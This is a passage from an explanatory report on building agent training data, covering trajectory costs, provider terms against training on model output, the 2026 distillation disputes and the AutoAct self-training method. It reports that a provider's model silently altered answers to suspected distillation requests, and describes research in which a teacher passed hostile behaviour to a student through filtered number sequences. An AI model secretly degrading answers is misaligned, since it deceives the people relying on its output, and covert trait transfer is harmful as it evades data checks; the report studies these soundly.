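Several other projects have reported costs of around 50 cents per trajectory. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, measured an average of $0.49 across 500 validated conversations in which an agent uses tools over several turns, which implies about $4,410 for their full set of 9,000. This covers model calls, mainly to Google's Gemini models, but not training. Their program retries a failed tool call instead of discarding the whole attempt. Without retries, the share of trajectories that passed validation fell from 89% to 54%, so each usable one would have taken about 1.6 times as many attempts.

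Judging trajectories can cost nearly as much as generating them. In *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.1 played both the agent and the apps it used, and generating a trajectory cost $0.30. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each finished trajectory three times at $0.08 a time, bringing the total to $0.54. The pipeline kept 60% of attempts when the agent wrote Python code and 48% when it made one tool call at a time. If these prices also apply to failed attempts, each kept Python trajectory cost about $0.90, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

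*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported a cost of $0.60 per trajectory for tasks on a desktop computer, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a second model that located items on the screen. It estimated that people had spent 4.4 hours on each task in OSWorld, a comparable benchmark, which would cost $8.80 to $110 at hourly pay of $2 to $25. Even at the lowest pay, the model-made trajectories were about 15 times cheaper.

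Trajectories can still be expensive when a task needs one of the newest models and many calls. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm directly and used the recordings to train a small, fast model. One successful cup-stacking episode cost about $18 in model calls. The next cost about $7, after Astra added useful parts of its earlier successes to its examples. Some episodes took more than 100 minutes.

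Those figures exclude failed attempts. In a separate test of closing a lid, Astra succeeded in two of ten trials, or five of ten when it also had examples of how to correct mistakes. At the higher rate, each success takes two attempts on average. The recordings were still useful. A small model trained on 20 human and 20 Astra demonstrations per task succeeded in 41 of 80 trials, the same as one trained on 40 human demonstrations. Kim and colleagues didn't test 20 human demonstrations alone, so it is unclear how much Astra's demonstrations contributed.

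### What a model's own rollouts cost

A developer who trains a model on its own rollouts doesn't pay for a teacher model, but still has to run the model being trained. This can cost more than buying trajectories. SERA reports that generating the same number of tokens with GLM-4.5-Air cost $0.13 on rented GPUs and $0.04 through Z.ai's service. The service may be cheaper because many customers share its GPUs, or because Z.ai sets low prices to attract them.

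The self-hosted model in that comparison was the teacher. A student may cost less to run, because SERA's 32-billion-parameter student fits on one large GPU while GLM-4.5-Air needs two to eight. But the cost also depends on how quickly the model generates text and how fully the developer uses the GPUs. Shen and colleagues did not price the student's rollouts.

SERA estimates the cost of two projects that trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on its own rollouts, assuming each Nvidia H100 GPU rents for $2 an hour. SkyRL-Agent used 4,601 GPU-hours, or $9,202, and solved 39.4% of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE used 9,180 GPU-hours, or $18,360, and solved 42.2%. By its own measurements, SERA reached 39.7% for $560 and 44.0% for $1,382. Those costs leave out the first runs, which would raise them to about $950 and $2,350, still far below the other two projects.

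Shen and colleagues' comparison favours their own method, SERA, because its price leaves out what Z.ai spent to create the teacher. SERA needs a teacher that is already better than the student, while the reinforcement learning runs had no such teacher. Shen and colleagues accept that a student rarely gets far beyond its teacher, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve the strongest models. The two prices are also a poor guide to the cost of rejection fine-tuning, since a single round of sampling and training could cost much less than a full reinforcement learning run.

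Environments can also cost money to use. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent by reinforcement learning with live web search. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees alone, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimated that search had cost more than $2,918 for WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for DeepDive, two similar projects.

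The paper lists the equivalent cost of its final method, which learns from a fixed dataset, as zero. That is true only for someone who already has the data. Closed models searched the live web to build it, and the 33,000 trajectories kept would represent roughly 370,000 tool calls at the average of 11 per question. Collecting trajectories from teacher models therefore incurs environment fees too, but only once for a fixed dataset, whereas a model that keeps generating new rollouts incurs them throughout training.

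### When self-generation saves money

Let a be the full cost of one attempt, including the model, the environment and the judge, and p the share of attempts worth keeping. Training on the student's own trajectories is cheaper per trajectory when

a(student) / p(student) < a(teacher) / p(teacher)

A student that succeeds half as often as its teacher has to cost less than half as much per attempt to produce successful trajectories for less money. This condition is much harder for a weak student to meet. Llama-2-7B completed 2% of ALFWorld tasks and GPT-4 completed 78%, so Llama would have needed to cost less than a 39th as much per attempt. At $1.34 per GPT-4 attempt, the limit for Llama is 3.4 cents. With a teacher that succeeds as often as GPT-4 but costs 3.6 cents per attempt, the limit is less than a tenth of a cent.

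Fees for environments and outside judge models make the gap harder to close, because they do not fall when the student is small. A fee of 5 cents per attempt adds $2.50 to the cost of each kept trajectory at a 2% success rate, but about 6 cents at 78%. Self-generation is therefore most likely to save money when the student already succeeds fairly often, the environment is free to run, and a program can check the result.

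A developer may also find suitable teacher trajectories that someone else has paid for. Shen and colleagues released more than 200,000, so a developer who uses them pays only for training, at about 5.6 cents per trajectory. The developer can reuse the dataset for many students. A model's own rollouts, however, become less on-policy as the model learns, so the developer has to pay for new ones to stay on-policy.

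Falling prices have reduced the savings from self-generation. The 35-call coding trajectory would have cost about $47 to generate at 2023 rates for the 32,000-token version of GPT-4, without caching. With GLM-4.5-Air, it costs under 4 cents. Cheaper computing also lowers the cost of a student's rollouts, so self-generation can still be proportionally cheaper, but the saving may no longer cover the engineering work. Larger savings are still possible on tasks such as the robot demonstrations, where a success costs several dollars. But usually only the newest models can do these tasks, and a student that rarely succeeds will produce few usable trajectories.

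## Dependence on the company behind the teacher model

A developer who can buy coding trajectories for a few cents each still depends on the company that owns the teacher model. That company decides whether the model stays available, who may use it, what they may do with its output and how much of its reasoning they see.

### Permission to train on the output

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their models to train competitors. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers forbids using output to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals contain a similar ban and also prohibit extracting output automatically. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic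 approves. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using Gemini to "develop models that compete with the Services".

The scope of these bans is unclear. OpenAI's business agreement defines more than fifty terms, but not "compete". A firm that trains a small agent to process its own invoices may think it competes with nobody, but OpenAI could disagree because it sells general-purpose agents.

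The business agreement has two exceptions. Customers may train models that classify or organise data, if they don't share those models, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. FireAct fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on GPT-4's trajectories. Today the exceptions would cover fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but not Llama 2. The exceptions may also cover a private verifier that only labels trajectories as passes or failures.

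A stricter rule applies to search agents that use Gemini's built-in Google Search. Google forbids customers from training on those search results, whether or not the new model competes with Gemini. Masking the observations might not be enough, because the student still receives them as context and Google also forbids customers to "otherwise learn from" the results.

These limits are contractual, and they apply even though OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the customer owns the output and Google does not claim it. A customer who breaks them can lose access and may face a claim for damages. OpenAI's agreement normally excludes claims for lost profits, but that exclusion does not apply to breaches of its listed restrictions, including this one.

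The legal position of someone who downloads another person's trajectories is less clear. The developer Eric Hartford argues that OpenAI's restrictions bind only the customer, not others who obtain the data. The business agreement gives this some support, since it defines "output" as what the service returns in response to that customer's own input. But this is one developer's reading. Anthropic also forbids its customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, so publishing a dataset of Claude's trajectories could be risky even if downloading it is not.

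### Access, prices and retired versions

The business terms also set how quickly prices can change and where customers may use the models:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a price change | 14 days | 30 days | Usually 30 days |
| Where customers may use the models | Supported countries | Supported regions | Available regions |
| Use of customers' data to improve models | Only if the customer agrees | No | Free tier only, with regional exceptions |

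Anthropic can also end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so a project that collects trajectories for several months could lose access to its teacher model partway through. Developers in China and Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere cannot start such a project with Claude, because Anthropic does not sell them commercial access.

Companies also withdraw old models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing code. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred academic papers had used it. OpenAI then kept Codex available to researchers through a special programme. In June 2025, OpenAI shut down the 32,000-token version of GPT-4, which developers had needed for long trajectories in 2023.

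After a company withdraws a teacher model, developers can still use the trajectories they have saved, but nobody can give the model new tasks, change its prompt or measure how often it fails. For example, the published counts for AgentTuning don't make clear how many tasks GPT-4 attempted. Rerunning the pipeline could settle that, but only while the same version of GPT-4 is available.

The company can also cause problems by updating a model without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of generated programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A pipeline with a strict parser would have rejected those answers, raising its cost per kept trajectory about fivefold.

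In June 2026, customers learned that a provider could also change individual answers without telling them. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that altered its responses to suspected distillation requests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to questions about AI development. Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

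Anthropic apologised after researchers protested. It said it had chosen hidden safeguards because they could be narrower and quicker to release. Willison reported that flagged requests now go visibly to another model. This matters to anyone who collects trajectories, because a script can discard answers from the wrong model if the service labels them, but it cannot detect answers that the service has secretly made worse.

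### Trajectories without the reasoning

In 2023, developers used the ReAct prompt to make GPT-4 write its thoughts as ordinary text, so they received all of them. Newer models reason at length before they act, and the companies that own them often withhold that reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary instead. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, listed competitive advantage among the reasons. Anthropic and Google have also returned summaries for many of their models.

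Training on summaries of the teacher's reasoning can teach the student the wrong thing. Suppose a teacher spends 2,000 tokens comparing three possible causes of a bug and rules out two, and the summary might read "The fault is in the date parser." Fine-tuning on this makes the student more likely to name a cause straight after reading the files, without writing out a comparison of the alternatives. If the student is too weak to make that comparison internally, it learns to guess.

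In the AgentBank experiments, leaving reasoning out of the training data hurt performance mainly on unfamiliar tasks, and GPT-3.5's explanations worked about as well as GPT-4's. A developer can therefore sometimes use a cheaper model to write the missing reasoning. But those explanations were short. A model that is given the right action is unlikely to write out the attempts that fail, and a student model may need to see them to learn how to search.

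Anthropic has made its models' reasoning harder to collect. An Anthropic help page describes restrictions on passing reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones. It warns that programs may need changes if they rewrite earlier turns, such as by compressing a long history or switching tools partway through. Agents commonly do both, so the restrictions can also create work for legitimate customers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic reported that the amount of reasoning extracted through its platform fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

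### Sending tasks and code to the provider

The provider of a closed teacher model receives the task, every file the agent opens and every tool result. This hardly matters for HotpotQA, but it matters a great deal for a bank that wants to train an agent on its own code and customer records.

Paid services offer some protection for the data customers send. OpenAI promises not to use business customers' data to develop its services unless they agree, and Anthropic is not allowed to train on such data. Google does not use prompts sent to its paid service to improve its products, but it logs them for a limited period to detect abuse. It does use prompts sent to its free service, and human reviewers may read them. For users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the paid service's rules also apply to the free one.

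Some data may still be off limits. For example, OpenAI's business customers are not allowed to send protected health information without a separate agreement. Other organisations may have their own rules against sending confidential material to any outside company, whatever it promises.

### Errors and traits that the student inherits

A filter that checks only the final answer lets false statements through, so a student model can learn its teacher's factual errors along with its skills.

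A student model can pick up its teacher's traits from data that have no visible connection to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had become hostile after training on insecure code. A student trained on its numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

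The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. A short calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and extra training shifts the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output under a squared-error loss, its own parameters shift by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two shifts is

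Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting parameters, because its J is different.

The 2023 projects were probably at little risk from this effect, because GPT-4 and Llama 2 have different base models. A model trained on its own trajectories always shares a base model with its teacher, so removing the outside teacher does not remove the risk. If the model picks up a bad habit in one round of training, trajectories that look harmless could pass the habit to the next copy. The experiments used deliberately strong traits, and it is uncertain how often ordinary agent training would produce something similar.

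### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others had distilled their models without permission, as Lawfare noted. Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

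According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, the abilities that agent trajectories teach. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished responses. It added that companies may use such campaigns to generate tens of thousands of new tasks. Together, these uses cover all four jobs in making a trajectory, which are writing the task, acting, explaining the reasoning and grading the result.

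Anthropic did not define an "exchange". If an exchange is one call to the model, and a coding trajectory takes 35 calls as in SERA's estimate, MiniMax's share would be about 370,000 trajectories and DeepSeek's about 4,300. MiniMax's share would then exceed the 200,000 trajectories that Shen and colleagues released, while DeepSeek's would be smaller than many academic datasets.

The three companies had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Anthropic's claims then grew. In a June letter to two US senators, it accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, treated distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. EconoTimes listed the report's figures for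 five companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

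The US government took up the complaint in an April White House memo that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as warning that such campaigns can also remove a model's guardrails. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

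*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The advisory alleged that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. It also objected that DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data.

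China's foreign ministry rejected the US claims and urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

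In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

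### Illicit extraction or normal practice?

Both sides accept distillation as a technique. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and notes that AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper ones. It objects to companies distilling its models without its consent. Anthropic says the accused companies used fraudulent accounts to get a service it does not sell in China, then used that service in ways its terms forbid. It says they gained abilities for far less than Anthropic had spent developing them.

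Anthropic also expects distilled models to lack the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible for a student trained only on successful coding trajectories, which contain few refusals, but the February statement includes no measurements, and a developer could add its own safeguards. Anthropic also argues that distillation lets Chinese companies offset US limits on advanced chips and makes those limits look less effective than they are.

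The first defence of distillation is that it is common. Reuters states that it is not illegal. FireAct and AgentTuning also trained open models on a closed model's output and published the method. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that borrowing goes in the other direction too, with prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. That comparison has a weakness, because the owners of those models chose to release them.

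Critics also accuse Anthropic of a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The comparison weakens Anthropic's standing to complain more than it helps the accused companies, since the settlement suggests that those who take material without permission may have to pay for it.

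It is unsettled whether any of this is legally theft. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. According to a US official, their Chinese counterparts were open to acting on such cases but made no firm commitment. The terms of service complicate a theft claim because they generally give customers the output. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, but the clause covers its rights "if any", which leaves open whether Anthropic has any rights in the output. A claim for breach of contract looks simpler, at least against a company that agreed to the terms.

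The size of the benefit is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges doesn't measure the benefit. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies could easily do.

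The evidence that some large campaigns took place is stronger. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that industry partners saw some of the same activity. But outsiders cannot inspect most of those records, and Anthropic benefits commercially from restrictions on its rivals.

### Open-weight teachers

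A developer can avoid most of these problems by using an open-weight teacher. Z.ai released SERA's two teachers under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The licence has no clause about competitors. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under the same licence and expressly allowed others to distil it.

Other open-weight licences are stricter. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model's output to improve any other language model, apart from derivatives of Llama 2. Meta has permitted this since Llama 3.1, but developers who distribute the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama".

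A developer who runs the teacher's weights on their own machines keeps the tasks and code in-house, and nobody can raise the price, close the account or withdraw the version. A second team can download the same weights and repeat the experiment. The developer also sees the teacher's full reasoning and its token probabilities, which on-policy distillation requires. Using the same model through Z.ai's paid service gives up some of these benefits, because the data again go to an outside company, but the developer can still switch to a saved copy of the weights if the service closes.

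A student model can still inherit traits from a teacher with open weights. Open weights may even make hidden inheritance more likely, because a developer can choose a teacher and a student with the same base model. Two different Qwen models might share a base, depending on how Alibaba trained them, but a GLM teacher and a Qwen student should not.

An open-weight teacher may also owe some of its ability to closed models. The US advisory accuses Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba of distillation, and Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training data for smaller Qwen models in 2025. This does not show that any particular teacher in the agent literature learned from closed models, and SERA's teachers came out before GPT-5.5, which Z.ai allegedly distilled. But a pipeline that never calls OpenAI may still use abilities that came from its models, and so may self-training that starts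 from a Qwen model.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data to collect. If Chinese companies rely on distillation as much as the US official says, the best open-weight models, and therefore future teachers, may now improve more slowly. The effect will be small if the Chinese developers are right.

A teacher model has to be better than the student at the task, even if it is freely licensed and runs on the developer's own hardware. The developer of the strongest open-weight model has no better open teacher to use, and in an unusual field there may be no model that does the work well.

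## AutoAct: training a model on trajectories it wrote itself

A developer without a suitable teacher model can have the student model produce its own training data. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 in *AutoAct*. They gave the model a few example questions and a list of tools, and it wrote many more questions with answers, then attempted them. They trained it on the attempts whose final answer matched the one it had written. None of the training data came from GPT-4 or other closed models.

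AutoAct also divides the agent's work among three small trained modules, whereas FireAct trains a single model to plan, call tools and answer. Comparing the two systems therefore does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design.

### From a few examples to a set of trajectories

The developer supplies the task's name and description, a few question-answer pairs and a library of tools. To answer one of the HotpotQA examples, an agent has to identify the hotel where Arno Schmidt was executive chef from 1969 to 1979, then find which part of New York it was in.

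The model generates more examples like these with the method Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Instruct*. They started with a pool of 175 hand-written tasks. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two it had generated, and asked for new ones. They added a new task only if its wording differed enough from every task already in the pool, which grew to about 52,000 instructions.

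One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and judged that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of GPT-3's answers were correct. Training GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers were useful because they were partly right or had the correct format.

AutoAct shows Llama 2 a random selection of question-answer pairs and asks it to write new ones on a wide range of topics, some easy and some difficult. A script discards malformed pairs and duplicates, then adds the rest to the pool that later prompts draw from. The sample commands in the project's repository, zjunlp's *AutoAct*, request 800 questions from Llama-2-13B, ten at a time, and later keep 200 trajectories. For ScienceQA, the model writes captions in place of pictures.

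One question the model generated was which spacecraft was the first human-made object to land on the moon, in 1969. No spacecraft fits that description, because the Soviet probe Luna 2 was the first object to reach the moon, in 1959, and Apollo 11 landed the first people there in 1969.

Before attempting the questions, the model reads descriptions of the 15 tools in the library, which include web search, an image captioner and a Python interpreter, and picks three for the whole task. On the moon question, it uses BingSearch, which searches the web, and Retrieve, which returns the first paragraph of a Wikipedia page.

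The model then works through each question in the ReAct format. The prompt explains the tools but, unlike FireAct's, contains no worked examples, a set-up known as zero-shot prompting. This is a shortened version of the attempt at the moon question, with the module that later learns to write each part:

| Part of the record | Text | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | I should search for the history of moon landings. | Plan |
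| Action 1: tool | BingSearch | Plan |
| Action 1: input | moon landing spacecraft | Tool |
| Observation 1 | Luna 2 touched the moon in September 1959. Apollo 11 flew in July 1969. | |
| Thought 2 | I need more information about Apollo 11. | Plan |
| Action 2: tool | Retrieve | Plan |
| Action 2: input | Apollo 11 | Tool |
| Final answer, some steps later | Apollo 11 | Plan and tool |
| Reflection | The question asks for the first human-made object, so Luna 2 fits better. | Reflect |
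| Verdict | Wrong | Reflect |

A script compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer, which the model wrote along with the question, and keeps the trajectory only if the reward is 1. On ScienceQA, the reward is 1 for the right option and 0 for any other. On HotpotQA, the reward is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer. If the reference is "Apollo 11" and the agent answers "Apollo 11 spacecraft", those shares are 2/3 and 1, so the reward is 0.8 and the script discards the trajectory.

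### Three modules from one set of trajectories

Qiao and colleagues cut each kept trajectory into training examples for three LoRA modules. Let S be the instructions and the question, and H the record so far. The modules learn these mappings:

- **Plan:** (S, H) → next thought and name of the next tool
- **Tool:** (S, H, thought, tool name) → input for that tool
- **Reflect:** (S, finished record) → reflection and verdict

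In the moon example, the plan module learns to write "Retrieve" after reading the search result and the second thought. The tool module reads the same text with "Retrieve" added and learns to write "Apollo 11". The reflect module learns from the last two rows of the table.

Each module adapts two of the weight matrices in every layer. For Llama-2-13B, this comes to about 6.6 million trainable parameters per module, or 0.05% of the model. All three modules use the same frozen base model, so a developer stores only one copy of it.

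Suppose a user asks the finished agent the moon question. The plan module writes a thought and picks a tool, the tool module fills in the input, and the environment returns an observation. The two modules repeat this until they reach an answer. The reflect module then reads the whole record and either accepts the answer, which ends the run, or rejects it. If it rejects "Apollo 11", the other two modules continue with the reflection added to the record, and the agent may look up Luna 2 next.

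### Results at three model sizes

The team tested AutoAct on 300 HotpotQA questions and 360 ScienceQA questions. They gave FireAct and AutoAct 200 training trajectories each.

| | HotpotQA: ReAct prompting | HotpotQA: FireAct | HotpotQA: AutoAct | ScienceQA: ReAct prompting | ScienceQA: FireAct | ScienceQA: AutoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.80 | 30.44 | 29.18 | 51.39 | 54.72 | 53.33 |
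| Llama-2-13B | 24.17 | 36.94 | 40.49 | 57.98 | 61.94 | 71.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 36.83 | 42.70 | 48.47 | 65.56 | 71.94 | 78.61 |

At 70B, AutoAct beat FireAct by 5.8 points on HotpotQA and 6.7 on ScienceQA. It also beat GPT-3.5, which scored 44.70 and 72.22 with its better prompt. At 7B, AutoAct was slightly behind FireAct on both tests. On ScienceQA, the 7B model scored higher when it reasoned step by step without tools (56.11) than after AutoAct's training. Qiao and colleagues attribute the weak 7B results to the small model's limited ability to write and solve questions.

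These scores are higher than a user would see from a single attempt. Reflexion, one of the comparison methods, is told when its answer is wrong and can try again. To make up for this, the team ran every other method twice on each question and counted the better result. If the two attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded 28% of the time would score 48% under this rule. In practice, a model tends to fail on the same questions both times, so the 70B agent's single-attempt score lies between 28% and 48%. The rule treats AutoAct and FireAct alike, but it favours whichever agent varies its answers more. It also makes the HotpotQA scores here incomparable with those in the FireAct paper, which counted exact matches.

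The test sets are small, too. If the two agents' results were independent, the 70B lead would have a standard error of about 4 points on HotpotQA and 3 on ScienceQA. The true error is probably somewhat smaller because both agents answered the same questions. The HotpotQA lead at 70B could still be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the ScienceQA leads at 13B and 70B.

### How much of the lead came from the data?

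Qiao and colleagues trained a single 70B model, instead of three modules, on AutoAct's trajectories to separate the effect of the data from that of the design. This setup is the closest match to FireAct, which also trains one model.

| Llama-2-70B agent | Source of trajectories | HotpotQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireAct, one model | GPT-4 | 42.70 | 71.94 |
| AutoAct, one model | Llama-2-70B | 42.81 | 69.72 |
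| AutoAct, three modules | Llama-2-70B | 48.47 | 78.61 |

A single model does about as well when trained on Llama's own trajectories as on GPT-4's. FireAct's lead of 2.2 points on ScienceQA amounts to eight questions out of 360. Splitting the work among three modules added 5.7 points on HotpotQA and 8.9 on ScienceQA, so nearly all of AutoAct's advantage over FireAct came from the split. Training three modules on GPT-4's trajectories would settle the matter. If the split helped those modules as much, GPT-4's data would again do about as well as Llama's own.

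The tie is still notable for a model with no teacher. Qiao and colleagues take it as indirect evidence that the 70B model's trajectories may be no worse than GPT-4's. But a model can also learn more easily from its own trajectories because they are on-policy. Llama's trajectories could therefore be somewhat worse than GPT-4's and still train Llama equally well.

The equal budget of 200 trajectories also favours AutoAct. Llama models needed about 500 trajectories in the FireAct experiments, and Chen and colleagues found that most improved further at 1,000, whereas AutoAct's gains levelled off by about 200. A developer who can afford 1,000 GPT-4 trajectories might therefore get clearly better results from them than from AutoAct. The two teams' results are not fully consistent, since 200 trajectories raised FireAct's 7B score by almost 10 points in Qiao and colleagues' tests but were too few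 in the original experiments. Their training set-ups must have differed in some way that affected the results.

### Why dividing the work helped

Five volunteers with a background in language processing compared trajectories from four methods without knowing which method produced which. They preferred AutoAct's trajectories, most clearly for the choice of tools and the inputs given to those tools. This supports the idea that planning and writing tool inputs are easier to learn separately. But three modules also have three times as many trainable parameters as one. A single module with matrices three times as wide would have been a fairer comparison, and could have closed some of the gap.

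When the team divided the agent further, giving each tool its own module, the agent did worse than with three modules and sometimes worse than with one. The loss was larger on hard questions, where the agent has to combine several tools. Qiao and colleagues suggest that one module for all tools can learn how the tools work together.

AutoAct also takes more rounds to answer each question. At 70B, it averaged 4.6 rounds on easy HotpotQA questions and 5.0 on hard ones, not counting reflection, compared with 3.0 and 3.7 for FireAct. Each round also needs at least two model calls, one for each module, so answers take more compute.

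Qiao and colleagues say the extra rounds help on hard questions, but on simple ones they can lead the agent away from what the user asked. The scores only partly support this. At 13B, AutoAct's lead over FireAct was largest on hard HotpotQA questions (32.92 against 26.06), but at 70B it was smallest on hard questions (38.35 against 35.86) and largest on medium ones. Each level had only 100 questions, so either pattern could be noise.

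The reflect module catches fewer kinds of error than the moon example suggests. Qiao and colleagues found that the model was overconfident about its answers and usually recognised an error only when the record contained an obvious formatting mistake or a lot of repetition. To notice that Luna 2 came before Apollo 11, the module has to check facts, which it seems to do less often.

Two other ablations (tests that remove one part of a system) concern the training. An agent with the same three roles but no fine-tuning did worse than the full system. Fine-tuning on all trajectories, including failures, gave worse results than not fine-tuning at all. Filtering had also helped in AgentTuning but made little difference in SERA. A likely reason for the contrast is that a capable teacher's failed attempts still contain useful steps, whereas a student trained on its own failures reinforces the mistakes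 it already makes.

### What the filter checks

AutoAct's filter compares two answers from the same model, one written along with the question and one reached after using tools. It therefore checks whether the two answers agree, which they can do even when both are wrong.

The moon question is an example of this problem, although the AutoAct paper does not give the reference answer that the model wrote for it. If the reference was "Apollo 11", the filter would reject a trajectory in which the agent correctly identified the first human-made object on the moon, and keep one in which it ignored the date of Luna 2. If the reference was "Luna 2", the agent would have to ignore the year in the question to pass. Either way, the agent learns to answer a question with a false premise without pointing out the error.

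Some of the ScienceQA questions have similar faults. One asks which of four processes involves the transfer of electrons between atoms: combustion, photosynthesis, respiration or electrolysis. The model's answer is electrolysis, but all four processes involve electron transfer. A trajectory that ended with the answer "combustion" would earn a reward of 0, even though that answer is defensible.

A simple model shows when agreement is a good substitute for truth. Let r be the probability that the written answer is true and a the probability that the attempt reaches a true answer. When both are false, let c be the probability that they are the same. If r and a are independent, the share of kept trajectories that end in a true answer is

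ra / (ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)c)

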